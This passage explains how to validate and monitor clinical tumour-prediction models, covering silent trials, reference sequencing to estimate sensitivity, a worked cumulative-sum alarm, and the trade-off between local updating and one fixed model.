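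Researchers often remove poor samples from published cohorts, which can make a model look more useful than it is. Suppose a model detects 90% of the mutated tumours it can process, but rejects 15% of samples from mutated and unmutated tumours alike. It then detects only 77% of all mutated tumours.

A hospital that tests 20 tumours a week, 15% of them mutated, would need about 33 weeks to collect 100 mutated tumours for the trial. A trial at one hospital, such as that of the *EGFR* model EAGLE, cannot replace a trial at another.

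For a model that predicts five-year relapse, a silent trial of a few months can test the data connections and show whether the scores look as expected, but not whether the predictions are right. No silent trial can show how doctors would respond to the model, so the FDA's draft suggests also testing some models together with their users.

### Monitoring when outcomes come late

Once doctors use a model, its predictions can change patients' outcomes. Suppose it correctly predicts a 40% risk of relapse without chemotherapy for each of 100 patients. Doctors treat them all, the treatment halves their risk, and 20 relapse. The model now seems to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrated it on these outcomes, it would predict a 20% risk for similar patients, who might then miss a treatment they need.

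The outcomes may also come too late to prevent harm. A hospital that relied on five-year relapse rates could use a faulty reagent for years before noticing, so it needs earlier signs of trouble:

- **Inputs.** Staff can track missing genes, RNA quality, tumour purity and the mix of patients. The FDA also lists duplicate records and mismatched data types as things to watch for.
- **Rejection rate.** If the laboratory usually rejects 10 of 200 samples a month and then rejects 20, it should check how staff are handling the tissue.
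- **Scores.** A change in the average score or in the share of positive results may come from the assay or from the patients. The statistical tests for dataset shift described earlier can help here.
- **Reference tests.** For a mutation model, the laboratory can sequence a random share of tumours to find errors directly.

The reference tests need to include tumours that the model calls negative. Suppose the model calls 150 of 1,000 tumours positive, and sequencing confirms 120 of them. The laboratory also sequences a random 85 of the 850 negatives and finds mutations in two, which suggests about 20 missed mutations in all. Estimated sensitivity is 120 / 140 = 86%. Because this estimate relies on only two observed misses, its 95% interval runs from about 63% to 98%, and the laboratory would have to combine several such rounds to narrow it.

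Before changing a reagent, sequencer or piece of software, the laboratory should run the same stored samples with both the old and new versions. Suppose 40 samples score 0.05 higher on average with a new reagent, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error is 0.06 / √40, or about 0.01, so the change is clear. If the laboratory compared 40 patients from before the switch with 40 from after, and scores varied between patients with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error would be 0.056 and the same change could easily go unnoticed. Staff should also count how many samples cross the decision threshold, since a small average change can alter treatment for patients whose scores are near it.

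### An alarm rule

Suppose a laboratory tests 200 tumours a month and, during the silent trial, the model called 15% of them positive, or 30 a month. By chance alone, the monthly count would vary with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 5. A simple rule would raise an alarm at 46 or more positives, about three standard deviations above the average. If a new reagent raised the positive share to 20%, or 40 a month, the alarm would take about six months to go off.

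A cumulative sum reacts faster because it adds up small excesses. The laboratory chooses a reference value halfway between the usual 30 and the 40 it wants to detect, and updates a running total each month:

new total = max(0, old total + positives this month − 35)

It investigates when the total reaches 10.

| Month | Positives | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | 3 |
| 3 | 41 | 9 |
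| 4 | 39 | 13, alarm |

None of these months would have triggered the simple rule. On average, the cumulative sum detects a rise to 40 in under three months and gives a false alarm about once in 12 years. A second total, which adds 25 minus the month's positives, can detect a fall.

When the alarm goes off, the laboratory should check for processing errors and recent changes, then sequence more tumours, rather than retrain the model. If the hospital has just opened a clinic for patients who are more likely to have the mutation, the model may be working correctly. The rule can also miss a real failure, because false positives may replace true ones without changing the total number of positives. If the reference tests show that patients are at risk, the laboratory should stop using the model until it has found the cause.

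### Local updating or one fixed model

The main argument for letting each hospital update its own copy of a model is that hospitals differ in lasting ways. Recurrence of colorectal cancer, for example, differed so much between Graz and Johns Hopkins that no single set of predicted risks based on similar clinical variables is likely to suit both. Assays and treatments also change, so a fixed model can become less accurate even at the hospital that built it. The FDA allows local versions in its guidance on change plans, and gives the example of ventilator software that a company retrains for particular sites. The company has to explain which local conditions justify a different version.

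The main argument for a fixed model is that everyone knows which model the evidence applies to. If 50 hospitals each retrain the model, there are 50 models to test, which takes 5,000 relapses instead of 100 if each test needs 100. A patient who moves between hospitals might also get two different risk estimates from the same sample. Small local datasets make overfitting more likely, and retraining on treated patients can lead the model to rate high-risk patients as low-risk because treatment prevented their relapses.

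Whether to update a model locally depends largely on how quickly the hospital can check the update. Sequencing can provide new labels for a mutation model within weeks, so local updating is practical if the hospital reserves some patients for testing and can go back to the old version. Labels for a relapse model take much longer. A hospital with 200 new patients a year, 20% of whom relapse within five years, needs two and a half years to enrol enough patients for 100 relapses and another five to follow them all. By then, the assay or the treatment may have changed again. For a relapse model, it is safer to keep the weights fixed across hospitals and adjust only the predicted risks locally, using outcomes from patients whose treatment the model did not influence.
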